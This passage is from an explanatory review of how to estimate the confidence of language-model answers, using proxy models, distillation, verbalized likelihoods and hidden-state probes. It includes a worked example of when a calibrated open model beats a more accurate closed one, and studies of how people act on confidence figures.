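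With the open vision-language model LLaVA 13B as the proxy, this score ranked GPT-4o's errors on three sets of image questions better than GPT-4o's stated confidence did. Lau and colleagues then measured how much a proxy loses by testing LLaVA itself, so that they could compare its internals with those of other models. LLaVA's own internals gave an AUROC of 0.876, and the proxies gave 0.840 to 0.875. Calibration suffered more when the proxy was very different from LLaVA, but a small set of labelled examples largely restored it. Lau and colleagues recommend proxies mainly for ranking.

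Having the adviser's own weights improved AUROC by at most 0.036, which counts against the claim that users need them. However, this result comes from one older model answering questions about images, and the score depends on disagreement among samples, so it does not detect errors that the model repeats in every sample.

In *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) estimate a model's uncertainty from a single answer to each new question. They first trained a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters to imitate the other model, using ten answers to each of 100 prompts. A second network classified answers as imitations or originals, and training continued until it could barely distinguish them. To score a new answer, they ran it through the imitator and used the logits at the least certain tokens. For GPT-4, the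 AUROC was 0.81 on TruthfulQA and about 0.70 on biomedical and trivia questions.

Imitation contributed little of this signal. The same small model had an AUROC of 0.78 on TruthfulQA before it saw any of GPT-4's answers, so most of the signal came from having a second model read the answer. The original model's internals can still give a better signal. On trivia questions that Qwen3 32B had answered, a score from Qwen's own logits reached 0.75, compared with 0.69 for the imitator.

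Plain text can also recover part of what logprobs would show. *The Art of Saying "Maybe"* (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to write a likelihood for each option of a multiple-choice question, then compared those numbers with the model's actual token probabilities. The highest rank correlation across six benchmarks was 0.71. Wang and Zhang found that asking GPT-5 mini for several candidate answers over five samples can rank errors with an AUROC of about 0.81, without a second model.

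Providers could make most of these workarounds unnecessary. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hold their models' weights, so they could train probes and return a confidence figure with each answer. They could also train a model to state its probe's score, as Xi and colleagues did with Qwen3 14B. Customers could check the figure against questions with known answers, as the owner of an open model has to do with a probe. Because the barrier is what providers choose to release, a software update could remove it.

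Weight access probably matters most for errors that a model repeats across samples. Probes still provide some signal on these errors, whereas methods that look for disagreement among samples provide none. Pinocchio doesn't rely on such disagreement either, but Hayes and colleagues did not test it separately on repeated errors.

### When better confidence makes up for lower accuracy

Suppose a closed model is right 90% of the time and always states 98% confidence. A smaller open model is right only 65% of the time, but its probe assigns 95% confidence to half its answers and 35% to the other half, and both figures match how often those answers are right. Acting on a right answer gains 1, acting on a wrong one loses $L$, and ignoring an answer gains nothing.

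A user who acts on every answer from the closed model gains $0.9 - 0.1L$ per question on average. For every loss considered below, a user of the open model does best to act only on the answers marked 95%, for an average gain of $0.5(0.95 - 0.05L)$, or $0.475 - 0.025L$, per question.

| Loss from a wrong answer | Closed model, user trusts 98% | Closed model, rescaled to 90% | Open model with probe |
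|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 14 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 19 | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The two models are equally good when $L$ is about 5.7. Below that, the closed model does better because it is more accurate. This range includes $L = 1$, the penalty AA-Omniscience uses. Above 5.7, the open model does better until $L$ reaches 19, where even its best answers are no longer worth acting on.

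Rescaling the closed model's 98% to 90% fully corrects its calibration. It also protects the user when $L$ is between 9 and 49, because someone who believed the 98% would keep acting at a loss. But every answer still has the same score, so the user can only act on all of them or none.

Calibration alone is a poor guide to choosing between the two models. The open model has the better ECE (0 against 0.08) and AUROC (0.83 against 0.5), but the closed model has the better Brier score (0.096 against 0.1375) and is the better adviser whenever mistakes do fairly little harm.

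The crossing point is sensitive to the closed model's accuracy. If that accuracy is $a$, and the user acts on a share $s$ of the open model's answers with accuracy $h$, the two are equal at

$$L = \frac{a - sh}{(1-a) - s(1-h)}$$

Raising $a$ from 0.90 to 0.95 moves the crossing from a loss of 5.7 to a loss of 19, where both models yield nothing. The closed model would then yield exactly twice as much as the open one at every smaller loss. A user comparing real models has to know the accuracy gap on their own questions, and it can be large. In Wang and Zhang's tests on open-ended questions, Qwen3 4B was right 52% of the time and GPT-5 mini 82%.

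The example also puts the closed model at a disadvantage by assuming that nothing can sort its answers. That was nearly true of GPT-5.6 Sol in Sánchez's tests, but not of several models in ConfidenceBench. Suppose an outside scorer divides the closed model's answers into 60% that are right 98% of the time and 40% that are right 78% of the time. The model's accuracy is still 90%, and the scorer's AUROC is 0.77, a little below Pinocchio's figure for GPT-6 Astra. Acting only on the better group yields $0.588 - 0.012L$, which beats the open model at every value of $L$. At $L = 9$ it is 0.48, almost double the open model's 0.25.

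The example probably overstates how well the open model's probe would perform. Its AUROC of 0.83 is higher than the 0.75 to 0.78 that the best methods averaged in *OpenHalDet*. Selecting half of all answers with 95% of those correct is also demanding. In Hayes and colleagues' tests on three models, Pinocchio could select only 14% to 21% of answers while keeping the error rate among them to 5% or less, though the benchmarks were deliberately hard. Steering is unlikely to make up the difference, because it has done little to reduce ordinary factual errors.

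A direct test would put the same questions to a small open model with a probe and to a current closed model with a text-only scorer. It would train the probe and the scorer on the same number of graded answers and compare the gains at several values of $L$. Li, Fang and colleagues tested no closed models. Hayes and colleagues scored both closed and open models without using their internals, but did not compare those scores with probes on the open models, so neither study shows which adviser a user should choose.

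### What people do with a confidence figure

The calculation assumes a user who acts on every answer marked 95% and ignores every answer marked 35%. At $L = 9$, a user who acts on just one in ten of the answers marked 35% loses 0.275 per question, which more than cancels the open model's gain of 0.25.

Real users are unlikely to be so disciplined. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants answered questions, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. The researchers told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. Seeing its answer raised their accuracy substantially, but only to 49.8%, so most would have done better by copying it. Explanations made them more confident but not more accurate. Participants who were more confident at the start were less likely to switch when the AI disagreed,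 and the odds of switching fell by about 42% for each extra point of confidence.

Participants in that experiment had one overall accuracy figure rather than a score for each answer. Scores for individual answers may help more, but the earlier research reviewed in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) found that they help people judge when to trust a model without reliably improving the decisions people and models make together. In one of those studies, people did better when the AI appeared more confident than it was. The paper starts with a calibrated model and adjusts for prospect theory, which describes how people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. This adjustment improved people's decisions. A calibrated 95% is therefore the right number to use in a calculation but may not be the best one to show someone.

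How uncertainty is displayed also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared showing uncertainty for a whole answer, for the relations within it and for single tokens. Participants trusted themselves more than the model in every condition, but the gap was smaller when they saw uncertainty about relations than when they saw no uncertainty. The researchers attribute this partly to greater confidence in the model. But in their unadjusted averages, confidence in the model was slightly lower and self-confidence dropped more, so the display may mainly have made people doubt themselves.

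Software can avoid these problems by withholding any answer that scores below a cut-off. This works equally well with a probe's score and with a score that Pinocchio gives to a closed model.

### Large open models, and using both

Some open-weight models are large. DeepSeek-V3.2 has hundreds of billions of parameters, and in Wang and Zhang's tests it was right 79% of the time, three points behind GPT-5 mini. Someone who can run a model of that size gives up much less accuracy than someone using a small open model, though GPT-5 mini is not among the strongest closed models.

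Probes are also useful on larger, more capable open models. In tests by Li, Fang and colleagues on Llama 3.3 70B, the best hidden-state method had an average AUROC of 0.80 across seven datasets, compared with 0.74 for the best method using token probabilities and 0.71 for stated confidence.

White-box methods are difficult to use on large open models because of the hardware required. Qwen3.5-397B, one of the models that Hayes and colleagues used to train Pinocchio, has 397 billion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone take up 397 gigabytes, so they need at least five accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Renting the model through an ordinary hosting API avoids the expense of that hardware but doesn't provide access to the hidden states.

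Users can also combine a small model with a larger one. *R2V Agent* (2026) trains a small model to decide when to ask a larger one for help, partly from the entropy of the small model's own token probabilities. Removing that signal lowered the success rate on programming problems only from 93.3% to 92.8%. On tasks in a computer terminal, the success rate fell from 93.3% to 90.9%, and ECE rose from 0.162 to 0.238. A substitute signal, computed from a separate model's scores for several candidate actions, recovered most of the loss, with a success rate of 92.8% and an ECE of 0.181. Access to the small model's probabilities therefore helped it decide when to hand over to the larger model, but mainly on the terminal tasks.
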